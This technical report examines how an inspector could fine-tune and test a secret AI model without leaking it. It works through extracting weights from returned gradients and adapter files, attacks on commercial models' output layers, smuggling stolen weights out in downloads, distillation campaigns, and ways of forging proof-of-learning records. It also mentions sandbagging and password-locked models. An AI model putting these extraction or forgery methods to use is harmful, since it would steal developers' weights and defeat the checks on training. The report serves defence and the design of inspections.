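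The argument also fails if the two sides have not agreed on the threshold in advance. OpenAI judged o3 to be below the High threshold even though the model had beaten the experts on three of the four biology tests that METR mentions, and OpenAI describes such decisions as holistic. An owner with that much discretion could accept the inspector's score and still deny that the model was dangerous. METR's request for clear criteria matters even more when the inspector comes from a rival state, which has no reason to trust the owner's judgement.

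For scores just below the threshold, Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, which means acting at a lower level of ability than the one considered dangerous, to allow for later improvements. If the dangerous level is 54% and further training might add 10 points, the parties would act at 44%. A wide buffer would restrict models that are safe, so owners will want a narrow one. The parties could estimate the width by running both the inspector's short job and a much larger one on the same open-weight model and measuring the difference. The hacking results suggest the difference may be small for a model like gpt-oss, but it could be far larger for a model that its owner has trained to resist.

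## What returned gradients and adapters reveal about the weights

Each call in a training session returns a result to the inspector, such as a test score, a log-probability, a gradient or a trained adapter, that the server calculates from weights the owner wants to keep secret. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count reverse engineering and theft of weights among the risks of deeper access, but expect that safeguards can probably contain them. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, list outside access to models and preventing model theft as open problems, and note that broad access may conflict with security. How serious the conflict is depends on what the server returns.

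### How one gradient can equal a row of weights

The earlier layers of a language model produce a list of numbers, h, called the hidden state. The last matrix, U, turns h into a list of scores, z = Uh, with one score, called a logit, for each token. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. U has a row for each token and a column for each entry of h. In the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, it has 128,256 rows and 8,192 columns, about 1.5% of the model's weights.

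Suppose the server returns the gradient of the loss with respect to h. By the chain rule, this is

∇_h L = Uᵀg, where g_i = ∂L/∂z_i.

Here g_i is how fast the loss rises with the logit of token i. An inspector who may write any loss can choose g. If g is 1 for one token and 0 for all others, Uᵀg is that token's row of U.

For example, a model might have a vocabulary of three tokens, a hidden state h of two numbers, and a matrix U with rows (2, −1), (0.5, 3) and (−1, 1). If h = (1, 0.5), the logits are 1.5, 2 and −0.5. The inspector sets the loss equal to the second logit, so g = (0, 1, 0). The first entry of the gradient with respect to h is 0 × 2 + 1 × 0.5 + 0 × (−1) = 0.5, and the second is 0 × (−1) + 1 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 3. The server therefore returns (0.5, 3), which is the second row of U. Two more calls, using the first and third logits as the loss, return the other two rows.

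Restricting the inspector to the ordinary loss, −log p for a chosen answer token, does little to protect the layer. With this loss, g is the list of the model's probabilities minus 1 at the answer token. The inspector sends the same prompt twice, first with token 1 as the answer and then with token 2, and subtracts the second gradient from the first. The probabilities cancel, leaving row 2 minus row 1, or (−1.5, 4). The inspector needs only these differences to copy the layer, because adding the same vector to every row shifts all the logits equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

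For the Llama matrix, the attack would take about 128,000 returned gradients, far more than the few hundred examples an inspector needs to bring out a skill. But a server that returned a separate gradient for every token position could supply that many gradients from a few hundred long documents. Tinker appears to keep gradients on its servers, but an owner of secret weights would want to confirm this.

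Gradients from deeper in the network are harder to use. They pass backwards through every later layer, so each number depends on many weights as well as the prompt.

### Rebuilding small networks from input gradients

For small networks, an attacker can untangle that mixture. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, studied companies that explain a model's decision by returning the gradient of its output with respect to the input. A purely linear model f(x) = w·x gives itself away in one query, since its gradient is w. The researchers then considered networks with one hidden layer:

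f(x) = Σ w_i max(a_i·x, 0)

Each hidden unit i has a list of input weights a_i and an output weight w_i, and it outputs zero when a_i·x is negative. The gradient at x is the sum of w_i a_i over the units that are active there. Moving the input along a line eventually switches one unit on or off, which adds that unit's w_i a_i to the gradient or removes it. For example, if f(x) = 2 max(x₁, 0) + 3 max(x₂, 0), the gradient is (2, 0) at the point (1, −1) and (2, 3) at (1, 1). The difference, (0, 3), is the second unit's w_i a_i. The algorithm finds each jump by repeatedly halving an interval, then solves a set of linear equations to determine the signs.

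With n hidden units, the number of queries grows as n log n, regardless of the number of inputs. An attacker who sees only the outputs needs more queries, by a factor of roughly the number of inputs. The proof assumes that the lists a_i are linearly independent, so there can't be more hidden units than inputs. The corresponding layers of a transformer usually have more hidden units than inputs, so the proof doesn't cover them.

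Milli and colleagues also trained copies of image classifiers to match the returned gradients. A copy of a small convolutional network for handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, whereas a copy trained only on outputs needed 1,000. For two larger photograph classifiers, gradients reduced the number of queries needed about tenfold. Averaging each gradient over slightly altered inputs, a common way to make explanations clearer, made practically no difference to the attack.

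Both the proof and the experiments use inputs that the attacker can change by tiny amounts. A language model takes discrete tokens, which can't be changed this way. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) gives this as one reason why such attacks don't carry over to commercial language models, along with attention layers, different activation functions, limited output precision and the models' size.

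### Extracting a commercial model's final layer from its outputs

Carlini and colleagues found another attack, which needed no gradients. Every response of the model is z = Uh, so the logits for all possible prompts lie in a space with only as many dimensions as h has entries. In the three-token example, every list of logits is a point in the same plane. Once the attacker has two independent responses, any third is a combination of them, so the attacker can infer that the hidden state has two entries. For a real model, the attacker collects several thousand responses and counts how many are independent, allowing for rounding errors.

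The same responses reveal the matrix itself in the form UG, where G is an unknown square matrix as wide as the hidden state. For a width of 2,048, this leaves about 4 million numbers undetermined. Returned gradients would not leave this ambiguity, because they are expressed in the model's own coordinates.

Commercial interfaces did not return all the logits. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bias to any token's logit. The attackers raised four tokens at a time into the top five, compared each with a reference token and subtracted the bias. They repeated this until they had all the logits. With OpenAI's permission, they tried the attack on five models.

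| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed the sizes. The recovered matrices for ada and babbage had a typical error below 0.001, after allowing for G. Before publication, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond a single layer and knew of no immediate practical use for the layer they had recovered. But the hidden size alone gives a rival a useful clue to the size of the whole model.

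### Extraction research since 2024

The next step is to determine much of the unknown matrix G, and *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) estimates what this would cost. Most models normalise the hidden state just before the last layer, which places it on a sphere. U stretches and rotates the sphere into an ellipse in many dimensions, so an attacker who finds the ellipse learns the stretching and the rotation. Finding it takes about 1.2 million responses for babbage-002, which cost roughly $1,000, and more than $150,000 worth of responses for gpt-3.5-turbo. For a 70-billion-weight model at GPT-4 Turbo's prices, the responses would cost more than $16 million, and fitting the ellipse would take thousands of years by a rough extrapolation. In September 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still returned log-probabilities,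 and only for a handful of models.

The ellipse also works as a signature, because responses from another model will almost never lie on it. If the owner gave the ellipse to a neutral party, that party could check whether the log-probabilities in a test came from the declared model. This would catch a careless substitution, but a determined owner, who knows the ellipse, could adjust another model's outputs to fit it.

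Other researchers have worked on attention, the part of a transformer that earlier attacks could not handle. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) gave a method for a single attention head. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, extended exact recovery to a layer with several heads. They send a sequence with one altered token and m copies of another, then vary m. The change in the output is

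R(m) = Σ c_i r_i / (m + r_i),

with one term for each head i. For a single head, if R(1) = 2 and R(2) = 1.5, the only solution is r = 2 and c = 3. With more heads, more values of m separate the terms, and other queries show which numbers belong to the same head. A layer with 8 heads and a width of 128 took 524,273 queries to recover 132,096 numbers.

The method succeeded in every trial when the outputs had 180 digits. When Kim and Kim rounded the outputs to standard 64-bit numbers, which have about 16 digits, it worked in 99 of 100 trials with two heads and a width of three. With four heads it worked once in 100 trials, and with eight heads or a width of eight it never worked. The attacker must also feed arbitrary vectors into a layer and see its output directly, which no ordinary interface allows.

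*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that recovering all the weights of a model with billions of parameters remains impractical, and none of the later results changes that. An owner can therefore treat returned log-probabilities as a limited and fairly well-understood leak. Returning gradients at the final layer is a mistake, but it is easy to avoid.

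### What a downloaded adapter contains

An adapter file can reveal information about the base model's weights, even though it can't run without that model. The server computes the file's contents from gradients, and if the job was very short, the inspector can recover those gradients from the file.

An adapter changes a layer's output from y = Wx to y = Wx + γBAx, where x is the layer's input. Call the gradient of the loss with respect to y the error signal, δ. The gradients for the two parts of the adapter are then

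∇_B L = γ δ(Ax)ᵀ and ∇_A L = γ Bᵀδxᵀ.

In the usual starting state, which *AILoRA* (2025) describes, A contains random numbers and B only zeros. The second gradient is therefore zero, and A doesn't move in the first step. After one plain gradient step on a single token,

B = −ηγ δ(Ax)ᵀ.

B is proportional to the error signal δ multiplied by the projected input Ax. Suppose A = (1, 0, 2), x = (2, 1, 0.5), δ = (0.4, −0.2) and ηγ = 0.1. Then Ax = 3, and B has the entries −0.12 and 0.06. From B, the inspector can tell that the first entry of δ is −2 times the second. The file reveals much less about the input x, since an input of (3, 0, 0) would have given the same B.

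Returning the trained adapter can leak as much as returning a gradient. If the adapter sits on the last matrix feeding the hidden state, δ is Uᵀg, apart from normalisation. One training step and one download would then give the inspector a row of U, up to a scale factor, even though the interface never returns gradients.

*LoRA Provides Differential Privacy by Design via Random Sketching* (2024) describes training an adapter as training on full gradients with random noise added. This noise can't be relied on for protection here, because it comes from A, which is in the downloaded file. An inspector who has both matrices knows exactly which projection the server applied.

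Longer jobs make individual gradients harder to recover because B accumulates the gradients of many examples and A also starts to change. *LoRA-GA²* (2026) shows that for plain gradient descent over a short run, the projected gradients still make up the largest part of the change. An inspector who is allowed to download the adapter after every step can also subtract each file from the next to isolate that step's change.

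Adam hides much more. Because it divides each gradient by a running measure of its size, the first step gives

B = −η G / (|G| + ε) ≈ −η sign(G),

where G is the gradient for B, the operations apply to each entry separately, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a learning rate of 0.001, the entries in the example become −0.001 and 0.001, and the ratio of 2 to 1 has disappeared. For a rank-16 adapter on a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192, the first step leaves 131,072 signs, or 16 KiB of information in a 256 KiB matrix.

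An inspector who controls the loss can get around this protection by multiplying the loss by a very small number. If this shrinks the gradients to about 10⁻¹⁰ and ε is 10⁻⁸, a common value, the step is about G/ε times the learning rate, so B is proportional to the gradient again. From the second step on, the entries also depend on the ratio between successive gradients, so they reveal more than signs. An owner who allows downloads would need to control the scale of the loss, the optimiser's settings and the minimum length of a job.

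### The size limit: 256 downloads

The size of the adapter file limits what any number of these tricks can achieve. A rank-r adapter is 2r/d the size of a square matrix of width d, so the inspector must download d/(2r) adapters to match the matrix in raw size. At a width of 8,192, that is 4,096 adapters at rank 1, 256 at rank 16 and 16 at rank 256. The number stays the same however many such matrices the inspector adapts, because the adapter grows in proportion to the weights it adapts.

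A rival with fewer than 256 rank-16 files can't have received the adapted weights in full, unless the weights can be compressed. But even 256 files may not be enough to reconstruct the weights. After a single step, half of each file is the random matrix A, which contains nothing about the model. Repeating a job with the same starting numbers gives the same file, so it adds no information. More importantly, a weight matrix W does not appear in the formula for its own adapter. The other half of the file, B, depends on the input from earlier layers and the error signal from later ones.

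In principle, an inspector could collect those inputs if each session starts with a new random A. Each download would then give 16 new projections of the same x, so 512 sessions would determine all 8,192 entries up to a common scale. To solve for W, the inspector would need at least 8,192 different inputs, or about 4.2 million sessions, and would also have to work out the matching outputs through layers of attention and normalisation. Using the same A in every session would prevent this without disadvantaging the inspector.

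The byte count matters more if someone breaks into the server. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) considers an attacker who already has the weights on a compromised server and smuggles them out in the model's responses. Adapter files could hide more data than responses. If the attacker could compress the weights to a quarter of their size, 64 files would be enough to hold them. Limiting the total volume of downloads protects against this theft, even when the owner doesn't know how the attacker got in.

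### What each defence costs the inspector

An owner can combine several restrictions, and some cost the inspector far less than others.

| Defence | Leak it closes | What the inspector loses |
|---|---|---|
| Keep gradients on the server | Direct reading of the final layer | Almost nothing, since the server can apply them itself |
| Keep adapters on the server | Gradients recovered from B, and large files for smuggling | A copy of the trained adapter as evidence |
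| Accept only tokens as input | Attacks that need finely adjustable inputs | Tests that disturb the model's internal activity |
| Fix the loss | Losses designed to expose particular weights | Other training methods when the standard one fails |
| Round log-probabilities or add noise | Precise measurement of the logits | Precision in small differences |
| Cap queries | Collection on a large scale | Repeated runs and second attempts |
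| Return only scores | Nearly all leakage of weights | The answers, and any explanation for a low score |

The first two restrictions are easy to accept. The inspector can still train the model and sample from it, and a cryptographic fingerprint of the adapter could replace the copy as evidence that the owner hasn't altered the adapter.

Fixing the loss restricts the inspector more and does little on its own. It doesn't make returned gradients safe, as the subtraction of two ordinary gradients showed. When gradients and adapters stay on the server, an inspector can extract much less with a custom loss. After one small plain gradient step on an example a, the loss on another example b changes by about −η∇L_a·∇L_b, a single number that mixes all the trained weights. A short list of approved losses, each with a fixed scale, would be a better compromise, because the inspector could try another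 method when the first one failed.

If the server rounds log-probabilities to one decimal place, each probability is off by at most about 5%, which hardly matters to an inspector looking for a jump in accuracy from 26% to 50%. Rounding can matter when the inspector has few questions, since Charnock and colleagues note that log-probabilities make results less variable. The owner may have to round fairly coarsely, because although Kim and Kim's method failed on most models at 16 digits, the attack on OpenAI's models worked with logits accurate to about 23 bits, or seven digits.

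*Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes altering the logits to conceal the hidden size. If the alteration is random noise, an attacker can reduce it by repeating a query and averaging the results. With 100 repetitions, noise of 0.1 shrinks to 0.01. The server can prevent this by adding the same noise whenever it receives the same query.

A cap on total queries would hurt the inspector mainly by limiting the repeated runs and varied learning rates that a reliable result requires. A cap on how many different tokens the inspector may ask about after the same prompt would hurt much less. Carlini and colleagues' method reveals nothing about the hidden size until it has more logits for each prompt than the hidden state has entries, which is several thousand for a large model. A cap of 100 tokens per prompt would block that method but still allow multiple-choice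 questions, which need only about four. Carlini and colleagues had doubts about such limits for public services, where an attacker can open many accounts, but an owner dealing with one known inspector doesn't have that problem.

Returning only scores is the safest option for the weights. A test with 400 questions has 401 possible totals, so each score carries less than 9 bits of information, and 100 scores would fit in 113 bytes. But the inspector would have to trust the owner's grading and could not tell a refusal or a formatting error from a lack of ability. For example, scores alone would have hidden the badly formatted tool requests that caused Oak's failures at hacking. To avoid these problems, the inspector could read the answers inside a sealed environment that lets only scores out. If the answers leave that environment, the inspector can use them to train another model, and none of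 the limits on gradients, adapters or log-probabilities would prevent that.

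## Distillation: how much ability leaves in the model's answers

An inspector who never receives a gradient or an adapter may still receive the model's answers, which can be used to train another model. In distillation, a developer collects answers from a strong model, the teacher, and fine-tunes a weaker model, the student, to imitate them. The two models can have completely different designs, because the student learns from the teacher's answers, not its weights. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. An inspector from a rival company or state could use the transcripts of a test to distil the hidden model in the same way.

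### Anthropic's claims about Claude

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of secretly distilling its Claude models. By its count, they exchanged over 16 million prompts and replies with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges | Abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording replies on politically sensitive subjects |
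| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Using tools, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding as an agent, using and coordinating tools |

The total averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, not much more than a test with a few hundred tasks would produce. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of variations of one prompt, all aimed at the same narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and synchronised their requests. Anthropic traced the accounts to the three companies through network addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's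 launch.

These are one company's claims about its competitors. Anthropic did not publish the logs, include any response from the three developers or measure how much their models had improved. It also has a political interest, since it supports restrictions on exporting AI chips to China and cites the campaigns as a further reason for them. OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek a year earlier (Semafor, *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks*, 2026). Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, describes the dispute as part of a long debate over what counts as fraud and what is standard industry practice.

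Anthropic has since reported much larger numbers in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies after the February disclosure. It attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators affiliated with Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Some companies also bought transcripts from resellers who had recorded their own customers' conversations with Claude. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, largely accepts Anthropic's account but doubts that the American government can do much about the distillation, because a profitable grey market supplies Claude to all kinds of Chinese users and produces the logs as a by-product. Since transcripts can be sold, even an inspector who trains no models could profit from leaking the owner's transcripts.

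In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claimed a reduction of around 90 to 99% in harvested data. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* points out that this figure rests on internal evaluations and that Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will hold. A 99% cut in the 16 million exchanges counted in February would still leave 160,000, and a student model can learn from far fewer. Anthropic again accused Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, of distillation. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

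### What a thousand examples can do

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, most of them mathematical, and had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning and answer for each. They discarded faulty examples and questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve. From the remaining 24,496, they chose 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring questions that had needed long reasoning. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100 processors.

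The table gives scores in per cent. AIME is a contest for strong American high-school students, and MATH500 is a set of competition problems.

| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | – | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| The same model after training | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| The trained model, made to reason longer | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
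| DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight student of R1 | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | – | 60.0 | – | – |

The AIME set has only 30 problems, so the first gain is from 8 correct answers to 15. Even so, the student performed nearly as well as the model that wrote its examples. Only 53.6% of those examples reached the right answer, but Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted the student to learn the reasoning process.

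They suspect that Qwen had already learned the ability from the large amount of reasoning in its pretraining data, and that the thousand examples only activated it. If so, Gemini's transcripts brought out an ability Qwen already had, much as Claude's demonstrations did for the sandbagging models. An inspector who leaves with the owner's transcripts could use them to bring out abilities in a model back home.

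Later work has matched a large distillation with fewer examples. *Ring-Zero* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B on 100,000 reasoning traces from its own trillion-weight model. It reports that these models consistently outperformed those distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which were trained on 800,000 examples.

### What the student must already know

The same examples can help one student far more than another. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) had 11 teachers each answer 5,000 mathematics problems and trained five students on each set of answers. The students trained on answers from one teacher, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, had average scores between 14.5% and 54.1%. These scores partly reflect the students' different starting levels, but the range is still too wide to assign a fixed value to a transcript. *Long-Chain Reasoning Distillation via Adaptive Prefix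 Alignment* (2026) adds that small models may struggle to learn from long reasoning.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) shows how much the results of distillation depend on the subject's difficulty. It trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on the reasoning of three commercial models and, for comparison, on questions with answers alone. GSM8K consists of primary-school word problems, and MATH of competition problems. Scores are percentages.

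| Training examples | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning | 51.8 | 12.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning | 53.6 | 16.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning | 54.8 | 14.8 |

Training on reasoning from strong teachers raised the student's score above 50% on the easy problems, but only to between 12% and 16% on the hard ones. Before this training, the student scored so low that it was probably not answering in the expected format, so part of each gain may have come from learning that format.

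A few hundred transcripts would be most useful to a rival whose model was already nearly as good as the owner's. A much weaker developer would need far more of them, because its model would have to learn the subject itself, not just how to use existing knowledge better. This is a problem for inspections between leading companies or states, where the inspector is likely to have a strong model.

### A token budget for an inspection

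The number of tokens that leave a test is

T = n × k × l,

where n is the number of tasks, k the number of recorded attempts at each and l the average length of a transcript. The next table assumes 5,000 tokens per transcript throughout. Anthropic does not give lengths for its exchanges, and some would have been much shorter or longer, so the last column is only a guide to scale.

| Source of transcripts | Number | Tokens |
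|---|---|---|
| 300 test tasks, one attempt each | 300 | 1.5 million |
| Training set of *s1* | 1,000 | 5 million |
| 300 tasks, tested at four points in each of five training runs | 6,000 | 30 million |
| Reinforcement learning with 32,000 attempts | 32,000 | 160 million |
| Training set of *Ring-Zero*'s students | 100,000 | 500 million |
| Claude exchanges attributed to DeepSeek, February 2026 report | 150,000 | 750 million |
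| Claude exchanges attributed to all three developers, February 2026 report | 16 million | 80 billion |
| Claude exchanges attributed to Alibaba, May to July 2026 | 151 million | 755 billion |

A single pass through 300 tasks produces 300 transcripts, which is less than a third as many as *s1* used and about one for every 53,000 exchanges in Anthropic's February count. If the vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits, so the transcripts hold at most about 3 megabytes of information, too little to contain a copy of a large model.

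But an inspection needs repeated runs to be reliable, which multiplies the number of answers, and testing the model after every few steps could easily take the total past the thousand examples of *s1*. Reinforcement learning produces the most answers. The expert iteration that Greenblatt and colleagues used on password-locked models produced 32,000 attempts in one run, 32 times the number of examples in *s1*. The inspector doesn't need to take these attempts away, because a program on the owner's machines can score and discard them.

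Some transcripts are more useful for training than others. Repeated attempts at the same 300 questions cover less material than 6,000 different questions would. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that training on 1,000 randomly chosen examples gave an AIME score of 36.7%, compared with 50% for their selection, although with 30 problems this is a difference of only four answers. Tasks chosen to measure one model may not be the best for training another, but a dishonest inspector could choose tasks for training and easily create many variations of them. *Prompting Test-Time Scaling Is A Strong LLM Reasoning Data Augmentation* (2025) built training sets of 90 to 900 examples by rewording prompts. An owner should therefore limit the number of transcripts as well as the number of tasks.

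The budget also leaves out what a person can learn by reading. One page describing an unknown software flaw could be worth more to a rival state than a million tokens of mathematics, and the state wouldn't need to train anything on it.

### Why the tuned model's transcripts may be worth more

A commercial model refuses some requests, and the company may hide its full reasoning from customers. According to Anthropic, Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning to make transcripts less useful for training. An inspector who has trained away the refusals and can read the full reasoning would get material that no customer could buy.

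Anthropic's account of Zhipu suggests that distillers care about this difference. Zhipu first tried to collect hacking solutions from Claude Fable, which has strong safeguards in that area. Anthropic says those safeguards hampered the attempt, and that Zhipu's employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because they thought both were less well guarded.

It is still uncertain how much transcripts on dangerous subjects add to the value of ordinary ones. Anthropic also reports, from its own research but without figures, that a distilled model can help someone achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the transcripts contain little about either subject. If this is right, general reasoning is already valuable, and an owner who withholds only the answers about weapons would protect less than expected.

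How much a rival gains from the inspection's transcripts also depends on whether the model is already on sale. A rival that can collect millions of Claude transcripts through false accounts gains little from 300 more ordinary ones. It can't collect transcripts from an unreleased model this way. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which were not available to the general public. For such a model, the inspection might be the rival's only source of transcripts.

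### Adapters and recipes

A trained adapter is worth much less to a rival than the transcripts are, because it needs the owner's base model. In another model, its matrices may be the wrong size. If they fit, the same position in the hidden state will usually represent something else, so a change that brings out chemistry knowledge in one model may do nothing useful in the other. If the owner built its secret model from a public one, the adapter might partly work in the public model.

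The training recipe (the examples, loss, learning rate and number of steps) is different because it could also help with other models. If someone stole the owner's weights, they could use the recipe to bring out the abilities the inspector had found. How much work this would save depends on how hard the abilities were to find. A single correct demonstration was enough to restore the sandbagging models in the AI Security Institute's game, and a competent thief would soon have tried that anyway. A recipe that took months of experiments and a specialist collection of biology questions would save far more work.

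Neither side can keep the recipe from the other, because the inspector designs it and the owner's computers need it to run the job. The owner can at least store it separately from the weights, so that a thief would have to break into two systems to get both.

### Scores instead of transcripts

Ordinary distillation is no longer possible if only results leave the owner's site. Scores alone don't show why a model failed, but the owner could return one of four labels for each task (right, wrong, refused or badly formatted). Each label would contain 2 bits, for a total of 75 bytes on a test of 300 tasks. Such labels would have pointed to Oak's faulty tool requests without revealing the requests themselves.

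Even small outputs can be harmful. DeepSeek's alleged campaign included tasks in which Claude graded answers against a rubric, and a developer can use such grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. An inspector could disguise this as a test by submitting 32,000 attempts from its own model and asking the owner's model which ones are correct. The verdicts would fit in 4 kilobytes. Greenblatt and colleagues recovered most of a hidden coding skill with 32,000 right-or-wrong scores. A limit on bytes would not prevent this, so the parties would also have to exclude tasks that ask the model to judge submitted work, or report only the totals from such tasks.

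In sealed grading, both parties first examine a marking program, which then runs on the owner's side and marks the answers before any score leaves. Multiple-choice questions and code with automatic tests suit this well. Free-form answers need another AI model to mark them, and that model can make mistakes. The inspector could measure its error rate by mixing in answers of known quality, but would still have to trust that the owner ran the agreed marker.

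Partial versions of this defence protect less. In *The Distillation Game*, training on answers without reasoning produced about 5% of the gain from full reasoning on GSM8K, but between two-thirds and nine-tenths of it on MATH, depending on the teacher. Students also learned from summaries of the reasoning, though less than from the full text. *Compress-Distill* (2026) found that students learned less from shortened reasoning than from the original at every scale tested, but the shortened version had only 12 to 30% as many training tokens. An owner who hands over summaries should expect to give away some of the model's ability.

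### Reading on site and deleting the trained copy

The inspector's staff could read the transcripts on the owner's premises, on a machine with no outside connection, and leave with only their conclusions. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need 75 hours to read 300 transcripts of 5,000 tokens each. A random sample of 30 would take 7.5 hours and would be enough to notice repeated refusals or tool errors. Nobody can memorise a training set of that size, but a reader could remember one important fact or a clever method, so this arrangement needs rules about who reads the transcripts and where they work afterwards.

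Sealed grading and a sample read on site would together give the inspector most of what it needs while the transcripts stay with the owner. The weak point is the choice of sample, because an owner who could predict it could edit those transcripts in advance. The inspector should therefore draw the sample at random after the owner has committed to the full set.

A tuned model that no longer refuses requests is a tempting target for thieves and for the owner's own staff. Deleting it after the test removes that target but does nothing about transcripts that have already left. Anyone with the base weights and the recipe can also train the model again, which took under half an hour for *s1*. Deletion can prevent the inspector from repeating a disputed measurement, so the owner could store the adapter securely until both sides have accepted the result and then delete it. The inspector would still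 have no direct way to confirm that the owner had not kept another copy.

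## Checking a training run by recording it and recomputing parts

An owner who runs a fine-tuning job for an inspector could train a weaker model or skip steps and still report a plausible fall in loss. The owner could also train the right model properly, then answer the test questions with a copy that was not fine-tuned.

The owner also has doubts about the inspector, who might run more steps than agreed, slip in extra examples or use a loss designed to expose weights. An inspector who dislikes a low score could accuse the owner of cheating, and an honest owner would need a way to refute the accusation.

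Both sides can first sign a description of the job that lists the base model, the examples and their order, the loss, the learning rate, the number of steps and the random seed. The server then rejects any call that doesn't match the description. This deals with most of the owner's worries, because the owner runs the server and can read every call. The owner still can't be sure, though, that innocent-looking examples are harmless. The inspector can't watch the server, so it needs evidence that the owner did the agreed work. One way to get it is re-execution, in which the owner records the run and someone repeats parts of it to check the recorded results.

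### Proof-of-learning and how it failed

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed such a record mainly to settle disputes over who had trained a model. The trainer saves the weights every k steps, along with the settings and a list of the examples used in between. A verifier loads one set of saved weights, repeats the next k steps and compares the result W′ with the next saved set W. The recorded steps pass if

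d(W, W′) < δ,

where d is the distance between the two sets of weights and δ is a tolerance for small differences between machines. To save work, the verifier repeats only the few largest updates in each pass through the data, on the theory that a forger would need large jumps. Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would cost at least as much as training, because gradient descent is hard to run backwards.

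Within months, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, reported a forgery that took much less computation. They altered training examples until these seemed to lead to whatever weights the forger wanted. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, could not get one version of this attack to work, and found that another worked only if the forger could choose how often to save the weights. But the team, which included all the method's inventors, found two simpler ways to break proof-of-learning.

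In one attack, the forger draws a straight line from the starting weights to the final ones, cuts it into tiny steps and declares a learning rate close to zero. Suppose the tolerance is 0.008, each forged update has a length of 0.001, and the verifier's repeated update has a length of 0.0001. The forged and repeated updates can differ by at most 0.0011, so the forgery passes whatever the data were. The other attack exploits the rule for choosing which updates to check. If the verifier checks the five largest in each pass, the forger computes five large updates honestly and invents the rest.

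Neither attack would work unchanged against an inspector who sets the learning rate and chooses steps at random. A fixed tolerance is still risky because honest fine-tuning steps can be very small. If an honest step moves the weights by 0.005 and the tolerance is 0.008, an owner who skips the step will pass. Fang and colleagues suggest making the tolerance proportional to the size of the recorded or repeated update, whichever is smaller. A skipped step has a recorded update of zero, so its tolerance is also zero and it fails. This rule stopped every known attack in their tests, but they could not prove it would stop others.

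### Fixing the data order in advance

*Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024) distinguishes forgers who alter the data or the algorithm and then run the training from those who invent the sequence of weights first and then find data to fit it. The second kind can produce contradictory evidence because, as *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains, two records that end in the same weights can make it look as if a model both was and was not trained on certain examples.

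Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, make this harder by deriving the random seed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(d_a) ∘ r)

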